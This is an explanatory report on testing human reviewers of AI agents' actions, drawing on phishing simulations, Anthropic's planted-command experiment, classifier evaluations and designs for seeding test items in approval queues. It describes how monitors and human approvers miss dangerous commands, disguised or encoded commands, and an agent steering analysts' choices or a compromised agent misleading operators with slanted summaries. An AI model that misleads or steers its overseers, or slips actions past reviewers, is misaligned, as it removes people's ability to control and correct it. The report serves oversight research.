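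Lain and colleagues conclude that people benefit from being reminded of the danger of phishing. Almost all the employees they interviewed who had seen the training page said they hadn't gone through it. But the warning email was a threat as well as a reminder, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a reminder. If reminders work but wear off quickly, that could help explain why the 15-month experiment found no benefit, since its emails came about two months apart.

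### What a single failure shows

Over the eight months at UC San Diego Health, 56% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing email at least once. In the 15-month experiment, 32% clicked and 25% took a dangerous action at least once.

These totals don't mean that half or a third of the staff are careless. The health system's employees received an average of 7.5 emails each and clicked on about 12.7% of them. If everyone had the same 12.7% chance of clicking on each email, 64% would click at least once and about 1% would click four or more times. In fact, fewer than 64% clicked at least once, and 3.5% clicked four or more times. Some people are therefore more susceptible than others, but one failure is a poor way to identify them.

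The university's records support the same conclusion. People who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people rather than to an effect of the previous click.

### Why a click rate means little on its own

The emails at UC San Diego Health varied enormously in how many people they fooled. These are six of the ten:

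| Subject of the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Enrolment in benefits | 7.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June would see its click rate fall from 31% to 2%, even if nobody had become more careful. Ho and colleagues suggest that emails that were easier to spot as phishing may explain why some older studies without a control group found large benefits from training.

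Failure rates also depend on whether a click counts as failing. At the university, staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails but entered a password in only 3% of cases where the test asked for one. Lain and colleagues did not count a click as a failure in their 2024 study, because people often open a link to inspect the website before deciding whether to trust it.

To make results easier to compare, NIST (2023), the US agency for technical standards, published a guide to its Phish Scale, which rates how hard an email is to recognise as phishing. The rater counts the cues that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious link. The rater also judges its "premise alignment", or how well its story fits the recipient's work. A fake invoice fits an accountant's work better than a nurse's. The two ratings combine as follows, according to Infosec Institute's *The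 Phish Scale*:

| | Fits the work well | Fits partly | Fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few cues** | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| **Some cues** | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| **Many cues** | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Rozema and Davis tested the scale by having the company's security staff rate 19 emails before sending them out. Two people rated each email independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Employees clicked on 7% of the emails rated easy and 15% of those rated hard, so the ratings predict behaviour, but the difference is only twofold. The health system's most successful email fooled 17 times as many people as its least successful one, so emails with the same rating probably still differ a lot. An employer can measure the remaining differences by assigning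 emails to staff at random and comparing the failure rates.

### Not clicking isn't the same as noticing

At the university, staff clicked on 12.5% of the simulated emails, reported 5.6%, and did neither with at least 82%. Some staff presumably recognised the email and deleted it, but others may never have seen it. In the campaigns that tracked this, staff opened only 35% of the emails. If that share was typical, staff clicked on more than a third of the emails they opened, so the 12.5% figure greatly understates how often they fell for an email they had looked at.

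A report is better evidence of detection, because the person has to suspect the email to report it. But the reporting rate misses people who recognise an email and do nothing. University staff who had reported one simulated email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. The gap may partly reflect who knows about the reporting button or is in the habit of using it.

Reports are also useful, even from a few people. In the 15-month experiment, about 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of the email and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a real attack reached 100 employees, the company would probably get its first report within five minutes. In the last five months, employees' reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. Some people reported a simulated email right after falling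 for it, which in a real attack could give the company time to change a stolen password.

On average, 68% of reports were correct, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Calculating a false-alarm rate would also require the number of legitimate emails people received and did not report.

### Scanners, filters and helpful colleagues

Security software often opens the links in an email to check them, and the testing system may record this as a click by the employee. This happened in two of the early months at UC San Diego Health, so Ho and colleagues removed all clicks that came from Microsoft's networks.

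Filters can also make staff failure rates look too low. In two other months, a wrong setting quarantined nearly all the simulated emails for a quarter of the control group. The researchers excluded these people's data for those months. Suppose the control group's true failure rate was 13%. If the researchers had kept the data, the measured rate would have been about 9.8%, because a quarter of the group had no email to click on. If the trained groups had failed 11.3% of the time, training would have seemed to increase failures.

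Colleagues who warn each other cause a similar problem, because someone who avoids a link after a warning might not have recognised the email alone. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study with more than 13,000 simulated emails, divided staff into 30 random groups to make such warnings less likely. In the 15-month experiment, the company sent the emails in random order and at random times.

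However, warnings also protect people in real attacks. Rozema and Davis found that someone in a group of employees reported an email before anyone in the group clicked on it in 36–55% of the combinations of email and group, depending on the training. An employer should therefore let warnings happen when testing how well the whole organisation would cope, and prevent them as far as possible when testing how well individuals detect phishing.

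### From inboxes to approval queues

Both dimensions of the Phish Scale apply well to approval requests. The cues would be visible signs of danger, such as `--force` in a command or an unfamiliar server address. Premise alignment would be how well the action fits the task. The branch deletion in the first section is a hard test because the user had asked the agent to clean up branches, and the command looks like a sensible way to do that. An agent's request to upload a password file while fixing a typo is much easier to catch. If one reviewer gets the deletion and another gets the upload, their results aren't comparable.

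Reviewers also need repeated tests, because approving one planted command shows as little about a reviewer as one click on a phishing email shows about an employee. Tests should also record whether reviewers report a dangerous request, as well as whether they reject it. A reviewer who alerts the security team has clearly noticed the danger, while one who rejects the request without comment may have had another reason. Someone who approves a bad action and reports it a minute later missed the danger at first, but may still limit the damage.

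Seeded approval requests have an advantage over simulated phishing emails, which can go unopened among hundreds of others. An agent that needs approval waits for an answer, so the tester gets a decision on every seeded request. The tester can also calculate the false-alarm rate from the reviewer's other decisions, once someone has checked whether the rejections were justified.

But failure rates from phishing tests are a poor guide to how many bad actions reviewers would approve. Phishing emails catch people in the middle of other work. Many of the employees Lain and colleagues interviewed knew the warning signs but were rushing through their email and not thinking about phishing. Dedicated reviewers should be more alert, because their job is to judge each request. A developer at a terminal is probably more like those employees, since their main aim is to get the code working and the approval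 prompt interrupts them.

Knowing about the tests can also change what a failure means. One employee told the researchers about opening two of the emails despite being completely sure they were bad. Others weren't worried about failing because it had few consequences. Similarly, a reviewer who assumes that any dangerous-looking command is a test might approve it out of curiosity, and the log would record a miss even though the reviewer had noticed the danger.

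### Do the tests measure vigilance or improve it?

Simulated phishing can measure vigilance reasonably well if the employer assigns emails at random, accounts for their difficulty and tests people repeatedly. Like TIP, it is better for comparisons than for predicting how many real attacks would succeed. The studies recorded clicks only on simulated emails, so they can't show whether the people who fail tests are also the ones who fall for real phishing. For TIP, covert tests with real objects at airports provide some evidence of this kind.

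There is less evidence that the tests improve vigilance. Training after a failure made little difference at the health system and may have done harm in the 15-month experiment. But the control groups in those experiments also received simulated emails, so the results show the effect of the training, not the tests. Regular tests might keep everyone more alert, including people who never see a training page, but comparing two tested groups wouldn't reveal that.

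An employer could check whether covert tests keep staff alert by stopping them for a random half of its staff for six months, then sending both halves the same test emails. It would need about 5,700 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between failure rates of 12.7% and 11%. A third group of the same size could receive the announced drills that Lain and colleagues suggest, in which an email identifies itself as a test and asks the recipient to report it. If the drills kept people as alert as covert tests do, the employer could use the drills as reminders and save covert tests for measurement.

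## What happened when dangerous actions were planted in agents' approval prompts?

Results from airport screeners and phishing tests only suggest how people would respond to a dangerous request from an AI agent. In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test that showed 1,053 people one dangerous command each while they worked with a coding agent. Of those people, 910 approved the command.

### One altered prompt per person

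Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it couldn't do any damage. Anthropic also checked how many of the same commands its auto mode classifier blocked.

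The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%, 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%). The classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%).

The confidence interval accounts for chance in which people took part, but not for the choice of commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used or what the commands would have done. If it used only a few, a different set might have produced a rate well outside the interval, since some dangers are easier to spot than others.

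### Would the two have caught more together?

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The number of commands that both allowed and the number that both rejected can be found by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
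| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This table shows, as the two percentages alone could not, that the testers caught few of the commands the classifier missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier's 89.0% alone. If the testers' 143 refusals had included all 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped everything.

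If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 13.6% of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16. They refused only 6, and chance alone would rarely produce a number that low. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too. However, if the study used only a few different commands, one especially difficult command could account for most of the 116 misses.

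The overlap matters because auto mode sometimes returns decisions to the user. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude may look for a safer way to proceed or ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In the experiment, testers approved 85% of the commands the classifier blocked. They might have been more careful if they had known the classifier had blocked the commands, but the experiment didn't test this.

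### Fewer refusals after 50 prompts

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to spot. If they had been, the classifier would probably have missed more of them too.

Anthropic doesn't report the size of each group. If only 100 testers saw their dangerous command after 50 prompts, the confidence interval for the 5% would run from about 2% to 11%, well below 17%. So unless that group was very small, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

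The difference could still come from who was in each group. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly chose when each tester would see the dangerous command. If the timing depended on elapsed time, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have been more likely to pass 50 prompts before the command appeared. Careful testers might, for example, refuse half of all dangerous commands and hasty ones none. The refusal rates would then be 17% and 5% if careful testers made up 34% of the early group and 10% of the late one, even if nobody's behaviour changed during the session.

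Habituation during the session seems at least as plausible, but it can't explain most of the misses. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or they may not have understood the commands. Randomizing when the dangerous commands appear would show how much the earlier prompts in a session contribute to the misses.

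### What one test per person leaves out

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show who was careful. Perhaps every tester had a 13.6% chance of refusing, or perhaps 13.6% of them always refuse such commands and the rest never do. A second planted command would distinguish these cases, because about 19 people would refuse both commands in the first case and 143 in the second. The first case would call for better or less frequent prompts, while the second might justify choosing reviewers more carefully.

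A rate for the group is enough for Anthropic's purpose, because the company was choosing a default setting for many users and mainly needed to know how they perform on average.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which is a more serious gap. If they refused 13.6% of those too, their d' was 0, meaning their refusals show no ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3%, the overall rejection rate among Claude Code's real users, their d' was about 0.8, and if they refused 0.5%, it was about 1.5. Anthropic could probably have reported this rate without extra testing, since the testers also answered ordinary prompts.

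Even without the testers' false-alarm rate, we know they let most of the dangerous commands through. A reluctance to refuse anything could not fully explain the gap between them and the classifier. If the classifier still blocks only 0.4% of ordinary actions, as in Anthropic's earlier test, its d' is about 3.9. To match that with a detection rate of 13.6%, the testers would have to refuse fewer than one harmless command in a million. This comparison is rough because it uses the simple formula, which assumes equal bell curves, and because the 0.4% comes from a different set of actions.

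### Did the testers have any reason to care?

The testers had no stake in the code, so they didn't face the risks a developer does at work, where approving the wrong command may lose a week's work or a customer's data. Some may have assumed that the study wouldn't let them break anything. If so, approving the command was a reasonable judgment about the prepared environment rather than a failure to read it.

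On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, as the hand hygiene studies found. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, think tests with planted flaws probably overstate real detection for this reason. The experiment doesn't show which of the two opposing effects was stronger.

Research on wrong AI advice suggests that putting money at stake may help only a little. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". When the researchers added deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI, people said "I don't know" much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct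 answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. However, the participants were answering questions rather than approving commands, and they had a small payment at stake rather than a production database they were responsible for.

It's also unclear how many testers could understand the commands. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but its chart caption, as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, calls them "paid developers". Someone who doesn't know what a command does can't recognise it as dangerous. But even if only half of the testers understood the commands, and everyone who refused was in that half, the detection rate in that half would still have been only 27%.

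### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic published the experiment in an announcement that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. The company sells Claude Code and says business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. So it had a commercial reason to show that people do badly at the task auto mode takes over.

The choice of commands could have favoured the classifier, which Anthropic built to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the planted commands came from those categories, the classifier may detect less than 89% of other kinds of harm. This would affect the comparison with the testers more than the testers' own result. People should find obvious dangers easiest to catch, so the testers' 13.6% detection rate would probably be lower with subtler commands.

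In Anthropic's favour, an outside vendor recorded the decisions, and the company published the counts as well as the percentages. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It kept one set of attacks secret so that Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to them. Across the shared and secret sets, the classifier missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. On the secret set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

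Apollo's test supports the figure for the classifier but not the one for people. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't lead to safe behaviour. He also noted that the classifier still allowed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. His agreement is informed opinion and doesn't replicate the result for people. To do that, another group would have to run the experiment with its own commands and also report refusals of harmless prompts.

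The experiment also compares the classifier with people answering prompts as they ordinarily do, not with people reviewing as well as they can. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* notes Anthropic's caveat that auto mode can't simply replace careful human review where the stakes are high. A database administrator who reviews three commands a week, with time to check each one, may do far better than 13.6%, but the experiment doesn't test this.

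### The people who investigate an alarm

AI companies also rely on human reviewers when automated monitors flag suspicious behavior by the companies' own agents. These reviewers usually investigate after the agent has acted rather than approving requests, but it is just as hard to tell from a log how carefully they looked. According to Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo, nobody has run or published a comparable test of these human reviewers, although Apollo has planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers.

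Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all the agents' activity and counting how many escape both the monitors and the people. This would test whether a person sees the dangerous action at all, which was a given in Anthropic's experiment. They report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people examine about 50 after automated filtering. If the filter chose at random, a planted flaw that triggered a flag would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The filter presumably does much better, but even perfect reviewers can't catch a flaw that it removes.

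### Predicting the action before approving it

Anthropic's experiment recorded whether people refused the command, but not whether they understood it. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026, proposes a way to measure both. Before approving, the operator types a plain-language prediction of what the agent is about to do. The researcher then compares the prediction with what the command does, not with the agent's description of it.

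Suppose an agent proposes the branch deletion from the first section. A reviewer who writes "delete my old local branches" has misunderstood it, because the command deletes branches on the shared server. One who writes "delete the matching branches on the server" has understood it, whatever they decide next. For a planted bad action, the prediction and the decision together distinguish four cases:

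| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction is right** | Understood the action and objected | Understood the action but missed the danger or accepted it |
| **Prediction is wrong** | Objected for some other reason | Approved something other than what they thought |

The remedy depends on why reviewers approve bad actions. If most of them wrongly predict what the actions will do, the prompts need to be clearer. If they predict correctly and approve anyway, the cause may be a deadline or unclear rules about what to refuse.

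Sabri's design compares three conditions. In the first, the operator only confirms the action, as in most agent tools. In the second, the operator makes an independent prediction. In the third, the agent writes a question to check the operator's understanding, which also tests whether a compromised agent could use its question to mislead the operator. The planted misbehaviour includes changed parameters, substituted actions or software packages, side effects the agent doesn't mention, and misleading summaries.

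The design also measures how often operators flag clean requests, which would provide the false-alarm rate missing from Anthropic's results. This rate matters here because having to write a prediction could simply make people suspicious of every request. The poster's abstract gives no results. If operators who simply confirm actions catch 13.6% of the planted ones, the study would need about 185 people per condition, with one planted action each, to reliably detect an improvement to 25%.

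Asking reviewers for a prediction before they decide probably makes them more careful than usual, as any question at that point would. At 20 seconds per prediction, 50 prompts would add about 17 minutes to a session, so an organisation would probably ask for predictions only on risky actions or a random sample. Somebody also has to judge whether each prediction is right, preferably without knowing whether the reviewer approved the action.

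### When the agent argues for its own choice

Operators could also defeat the method by copying the agent's description into the prediction box. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that people readily adopt an agent's reasoning, often without saying so. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin studied 50 analysts who worked with Claude Code. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, all had experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what.

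The analysts had to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand it. This involved four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity and whether to count every farm or only those in the programme. For each choice, the researchers secretly told the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random, without distorting the data. The agent was also supposed to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

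The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The share ranged from 81% to 92% across the individual choices, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. If half of the analysts would have chosen that option anyway, the agent must have swayed about 72% of the rest.

Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Because the researchers assigned the agent's position at random, this gap is strong evidence that the agent changed people's minds.

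The 86% is the rate at which analysts agreed with the agent, not the rate at which they missed something bad. Both options were defensible, so an analyst could examine the agent's argument closely, find it convincing and switch for good reasons. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 86% of dangerous commands that testers approved in the other experiment. Pistillo and colleagues cite the study to support their concern that people may rubber-stamp agents' proposals, but it supports the narrower claim that an agent can steer decisions that formally belong to a person. To measure rubber-stamping, the researchers would have had to make some of the agent's options clearly wrong.

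The agent's influence was weaker where the analysts had results to check against. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. The researchers explain that this recommendation depended more on the calculated effect and a threshold set for the programme. TecnoAndroid reports that in the main statistical model, the agent's effect on the overall recommendation was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.069, one-tailed). Approval requests may work the same way, since a reviewer who can compare the number of accounts a script will delete with the number expected doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation alone.

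The researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences and tested only one task with one model, so the effect in ordinary work may be smaller. Working with the agent may also have helped the analysts. Three of the 50 who used it made serious errors in their methods, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without it, but those 11 had less experience on average.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the analysts who gave it more credit. So a sensible written reason for approving an action may be the agent's reason in the reviewer's words,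 and asking reviewers whether they decided for themselves won't reveal whether it is.

According to Mediafax, one remedy the researchers propose is to ask for the expert's opinion before the agent makes a recommendation. An organisation can then compare that opinion with the final decision to see how often the agent changes a reviewer's mind. This step alone doesn't keep people independent, because the 60% who switched had already stated a preference.

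## How would planted tests be run in an agent's approval queue?

Anthropic tested each of its hired testers once, in an environment built for the purpose. A company that wants to measure its own reviewers' performance would have to plant tests repeatedly among real requests during normal work. No company seems to have published results from doing this. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI still lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

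Other fields have more experience with planted tests. American clinical laboratories must process test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. Companies that employ people to label data or moderate online posts often mix in items whose correct answer they already know. This is probably the closest precedent, because that work is also a stream of quick judgments. But planting a test is easier there, because a photo or post can be judged on its own and a wrong label doesn't delete anything. An agent's request belongs to a task that the reviewer may have followed for an hour, and approving it normally sets off an action.

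Consider a company with ten reviewers who each decide 60 requests a day, 2% of which are planted bad actions.

### Naming the actions to catch

The company first has to decide which kinds of bad action its reviewers should catch. Past incidents are a good source. The first three rows below come from actions that Anthropic describes auto mode stopping within Anthropic itself. The last row comes from the 125 test actions that Turan wrote, some of which disguise a command by encoding it or using look-alike letters.

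| Class | Planted bad request | Acceptable control |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive permission | Give a billing tool full administrator rights | Give it read-only access to billing |
| Leak | Publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site | Upload it to the company's own drive |
| Over-broad destruction | Stop every process on a shared cluster | Stop only the processes the agent started |
| Disguise | Decode a block of text and run it, which deletes files | Decode a test file and display it |

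The last column contains control items, which are acceptable requests that resemble bad ones. Real requests already provide a false-alarm rate, but most of them are easy to approve. A reviewer might refuse 60% of the bad items, 5% of ordinary requests and 50% of the controls. That reviewer's d' is 1.90 when measured against ordinary requests but only 0.25 against the controls, because the reviewer is mostly reacting to alarming words. Turan's collection has 12 such controls, including `rm -rf node_modules`, which looks drastic but only deletes downloaded software that a developer can easily restore.

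Some of the planted bad items should look normal, because a programme that plants only obvious dangers would not detect reviewers who miss hidden defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that produced correct results, visible failures or silent defects. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had found evidence of the defect but misread it.

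### Making an item fit the task

As with simulated phishing emails, a planted request that doesn't fit the task is too easy to catch. If an agent fixing a typo asks for administrator rights to the billing system, a reviewer could refuse without understanding what those rights allow. But real attacks can look just as odd, because instructions hidden in a document can divert an agent from its task. The company should therefore include some off-task requests and score them separately.

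The easiest way to make a planted request blend in with real ones is to alter a request the agent has just made, much as Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt in its experiment. If the agent asks for read-only access to billing, the reviewer sees a request for administrator rights instead. This works only for dangers that a small edit to an ordinary request can introduce.

Careful reviewers are more likely than careless ones to discover that an item is a test. They may open the script that a command would run and find that it doesn't exist, or ask the agent why it needs the access and get an answer that doesn't match the request. The company therefore needs supporting files for each item, and should record an investigation as a separate outcome. Otherwise it may discard its best reviewers' results as spoiled tests.

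Control items also help the company find giveaways, such as an invented server name or unusual formatting. The company can show some colleagues an even mix of controls and real, acceptable requests, and ask which ones are planted. None of these requests is dangerous, so colleagues can't use danger to identify the planted ones. If they are right much more than half the time, something else is giving the controls away.

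### Who decides that an item is bad?

The writer's opinion alone is a weak standard for deciding whether a planted item is bad. If 10 of 50 "bad" items are acceptable, a reviewer who judges all 50 correctly will score only 80%. Turan labelled all 125 of his actions himself, and the majority verdict of three characters played by a language model matched his labels only 74% of the time, though people might agree with him more often.

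*Tampered ML* (2026), a study of whether AI models can spot flaws in experimental designs, used a two-step procedure that would suit approval requests. Human judges saw an original design next to an altered one and chose the sounder of the two. They then learned what the flaw was and rated it as valid, ambiguous or invalid.

The second step matters because judges may overlook a subtle flaw but recognise it as serious once they see it. A company that kept only the items whose flaws its judges spotted unaided would discard the difficult ones. The first step gives a rough idea of difficulty, although choosing between two versions is easier than noticing a problem in a single request that nobody has called suspicious.

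### Inserting a request that can't run

The software should decide at random whether to plant a test item, with the same small chance at every request. If tests came at every 50th request, reviewers could learn to expect them. With independent draws, a test is as likely right after the last one as at any other time.

The draw will sometimes come when no test item fits the agent's task. If the software waits until one fits, the tests will be concentrated in the kinds of work for which the company has written many items, such as database changes. The software should instead log the missed draws, so that the company can see which work it isn't testing.

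*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's harness, the software that turns a language model's output into actions and may also contain the approval step. The harness is the natural place to insert a test. It holds back the agent's real request, shows the planted one and waits for the answer. Neither a Yes nor a No should reach the agent or the part that runs commands. The harness then shows the reviewer a notice that the request was a test and presents the real one for a separate decision. If a fault leaves it unclear whether a request is real, the harness should run nothing.

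A planted command can do damage even if it never runs. Many tools let reviewers approve a command and turn off future prompts for similar ones, and Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either chosen this option for shell commands or worked in the mode that skips permission prompts. If the harness saved a rule from a planted request, it would later let real commands of the same kind through. Another reviewer might refuse the planted command and then type it by hand, like the developer in an earlier survey who preferred to do deletions personally. Planted commands should therefore point to decoys, such as a copy of a database with invented customers.

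Telling reviewers immediately after they decide that an item was a test limits these risks. It also keeps a reviewer who refused the action from changing passwords or starting an emergency investigation. But reviewers will then recognize the item if it is reused, and they talk to each other about the tests. The ten reviewers would complete about 250 tests a month, or about 25 each, so each would see nearly all of a 50-item library within two months.

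### Keeping tests out of the records

The company should record planted tests in a separate register with restricted access, not in the ordinary approval log. If the log showed that a reviewer had approved a test command to delete the customer database, an auditor who found the entry a year later would look for an incident that never happened. An authorised person can use the register to explain any gap in the main log.

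Training data need the same protection. Every 10,000 requests would include 200 planted bad actions. If reviewers catch 60% of them, they approve the other 80. If 0.1% of the remaining requests are bad and reviewers catch these at the same rate, they approve about four real bad actions. A system that used all these decisions to learn what people find acceptable would be trained on 20 times as many wrongly approved tests as wrongly approved real actions.

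Refusals can mislead too. If the harness altered a harmless request and recorded the refusal against the original, the agent would learn to avoid an acceptable action. The same problem would affect tools that set permissions from past decisions.

### Eighty-three days for 100 tests

If a reviewer handles 60 requests a day and 2% are planted, they get 1.2 tests a day, so 100 tests take about 83 working days, or four months. If they catch 60 of the 100, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. With 15 caught out of 25 after one month, the range would be 39% to 79%. The reviewer's habits may change before the company has a usable figure.

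The team of ten gets 12 tests a day, so it reaches 100 in just over eight working days. Reliably detecting a fall in the team's rate from 60% to 50% takes about 390 tests before the fall and another 390 after it, with each set taking around 32 working days. Measuring a separate rate for each of four classes of bad action takes four times as many tests as measuring a single overall rate with the same precision.

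Pooling hides differences between people, since a team rate of 60% could come from five reviewers at 90% and five at 30%. A compromise is to estimate each person's rate as a weighted average of their own score and the team's, giving their own score more weight as the tests accumulate. If reviewers' true rates typically differ from the team's 60% by about 10 percentage points, the score of someone who catches 3 of 10 tests gets a weight of about 0.3, and their estimated rate is 51%. After they catch 30 of 100, the weight is about 0.8 and the estimate is 36%. This weight is the reliability that researchers calculate for scores in threat image projection.

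The company also needs many different items, no matter how many people answer them. If detection rates typically vary by 25 points across items, the choice of items alone could easily put a result based on five items off by 11 points. With 50 items, that error falls to 3.5 points.

Planted tests are impractical for rare decisions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the major decisions that AI companies reserve for people, such as whether to start a large training run. A company that planted one a year would need a century to collect 100 results. It could use simulated exercises instead, though people would probably take more care in them.

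### Is the stricter reviewer better?

Suppose the programme produces these figures for two reviewers.

| | Elena | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 30% |
| d' | 1.90 | 1.37 |

Farid catches more bad actions, but Elena seems better at telling bad actions from acceptable ones. But with 100 bad and 100 acceptable items each, the 0.53 gap between them has a standard error of about 0.31, so it could be due to chance. Each also decides almost 5,000 real requests in the 83 days it takes to collect 100 tests. Using those requests to estimate the false-alarm rate lowers the standard error to about 0.19, although somebody has to check at least a sample of the refusals.

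A deeper problem with this comparison is that d' can fall when people become more cautious, even if they are no worse at the task. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked airport screeners to inspect some images as usual, and to clear others only if they recognised every object as harmless. Among the 21 of 31 screeners who became stricter, detection of familiar items rose from 79% to 90% and false alarms rose from 9% to 25%. Their d' fell from 2.25 to 2.01, but their dₐ, which allows for bell curves of different widths, hardly changed.

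Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating dₐ with a width ratio of 0.5 alongside d', which assumes a ratio of 1. Elena's dₐ is 1.36 and Farid's is 1.40, so her advantage disappears. Nobody knows which ratio is right for approval requests. A company could estimate it by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision, as the researchers did with another 124 screeners.

Which reviewer the company should prefer also depends on how much more damage a miss does than a needless refusal, which neither measure includes. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, Elena misses four and wrongly refuses about 50, while Farid misses two and wrongly refuses about 297. Farid therefore catches two more bad requests but wrongly refuses almost 250 more good ones, so he is the better choice only if a miss does more than about 124 times as much damage as a needless refusal. Turan's calculations used a ratio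 of 50 to 1 for the most dangerous actions, which would favour Elena. The ratio may be in the thousands for a command that could destroy a company's only backup, and Farid would then be the better choice.

### From planted errors to real ones

Software testers have a way of using planted errors to estimate how many real ones exist. It is called error seeding, and is usually credited to the computer scientist Harlan Mills. Someone adds known errors to a program, and testers who don't know where they are look for errors of any kind:

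estimated real errors = real errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

Suppose the testers find 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, along with 6 real ones. Those 6 are presumably also about 60% of the real errors, so the estimated total is 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10, with four still to be found.

In an approval queue, the real errors found are the requests that reviewers refused and a second person confirmed as bad. The method estimates how many errors reviewers missed, so nobody has to re-review thousands of approvals. But the estimate is imprecise with so few tests. A score of 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate of 36% to 81%, and that uncertainty alone means the number of real errors could be anywhere between 7 and 17.

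More tests would narrow that range, but they wouldn't help if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted actions but only 30% of the real bad ones. If they caught 6 real ones, there were 20 in total and 14 got through, but the formula would still estimate 10 in total and 4 missed. The estimated total is too low by a factor of two because reviewers catch planted actions at twice the rate of real ones. Difficulty ratings like those for simulated phishing can reduce the mismatch. The company can also plant copies of real bad actions that reviewers once approved, but using only past misses would make the test too hard and the estimate too high. The best check on the result is to re-review some real approvals occasionally.

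### With the automated checker missing or wrong

In many queues, an automated checker examines each action first, and people see only some of the requests or see them with the checker's verdict. What the tests measure therefore depends on where the company inserts them. If it plants them before a checker that blocks 89% of bad actions, as Anthropic's classifier did in its experiment, only 11 in 100 get through, so giving reviewers 100 tests would take about 900 planted items. Planting them after the checker takes far fewer, but they should be actions the checker misses, since those are the dangers people are there to catch.

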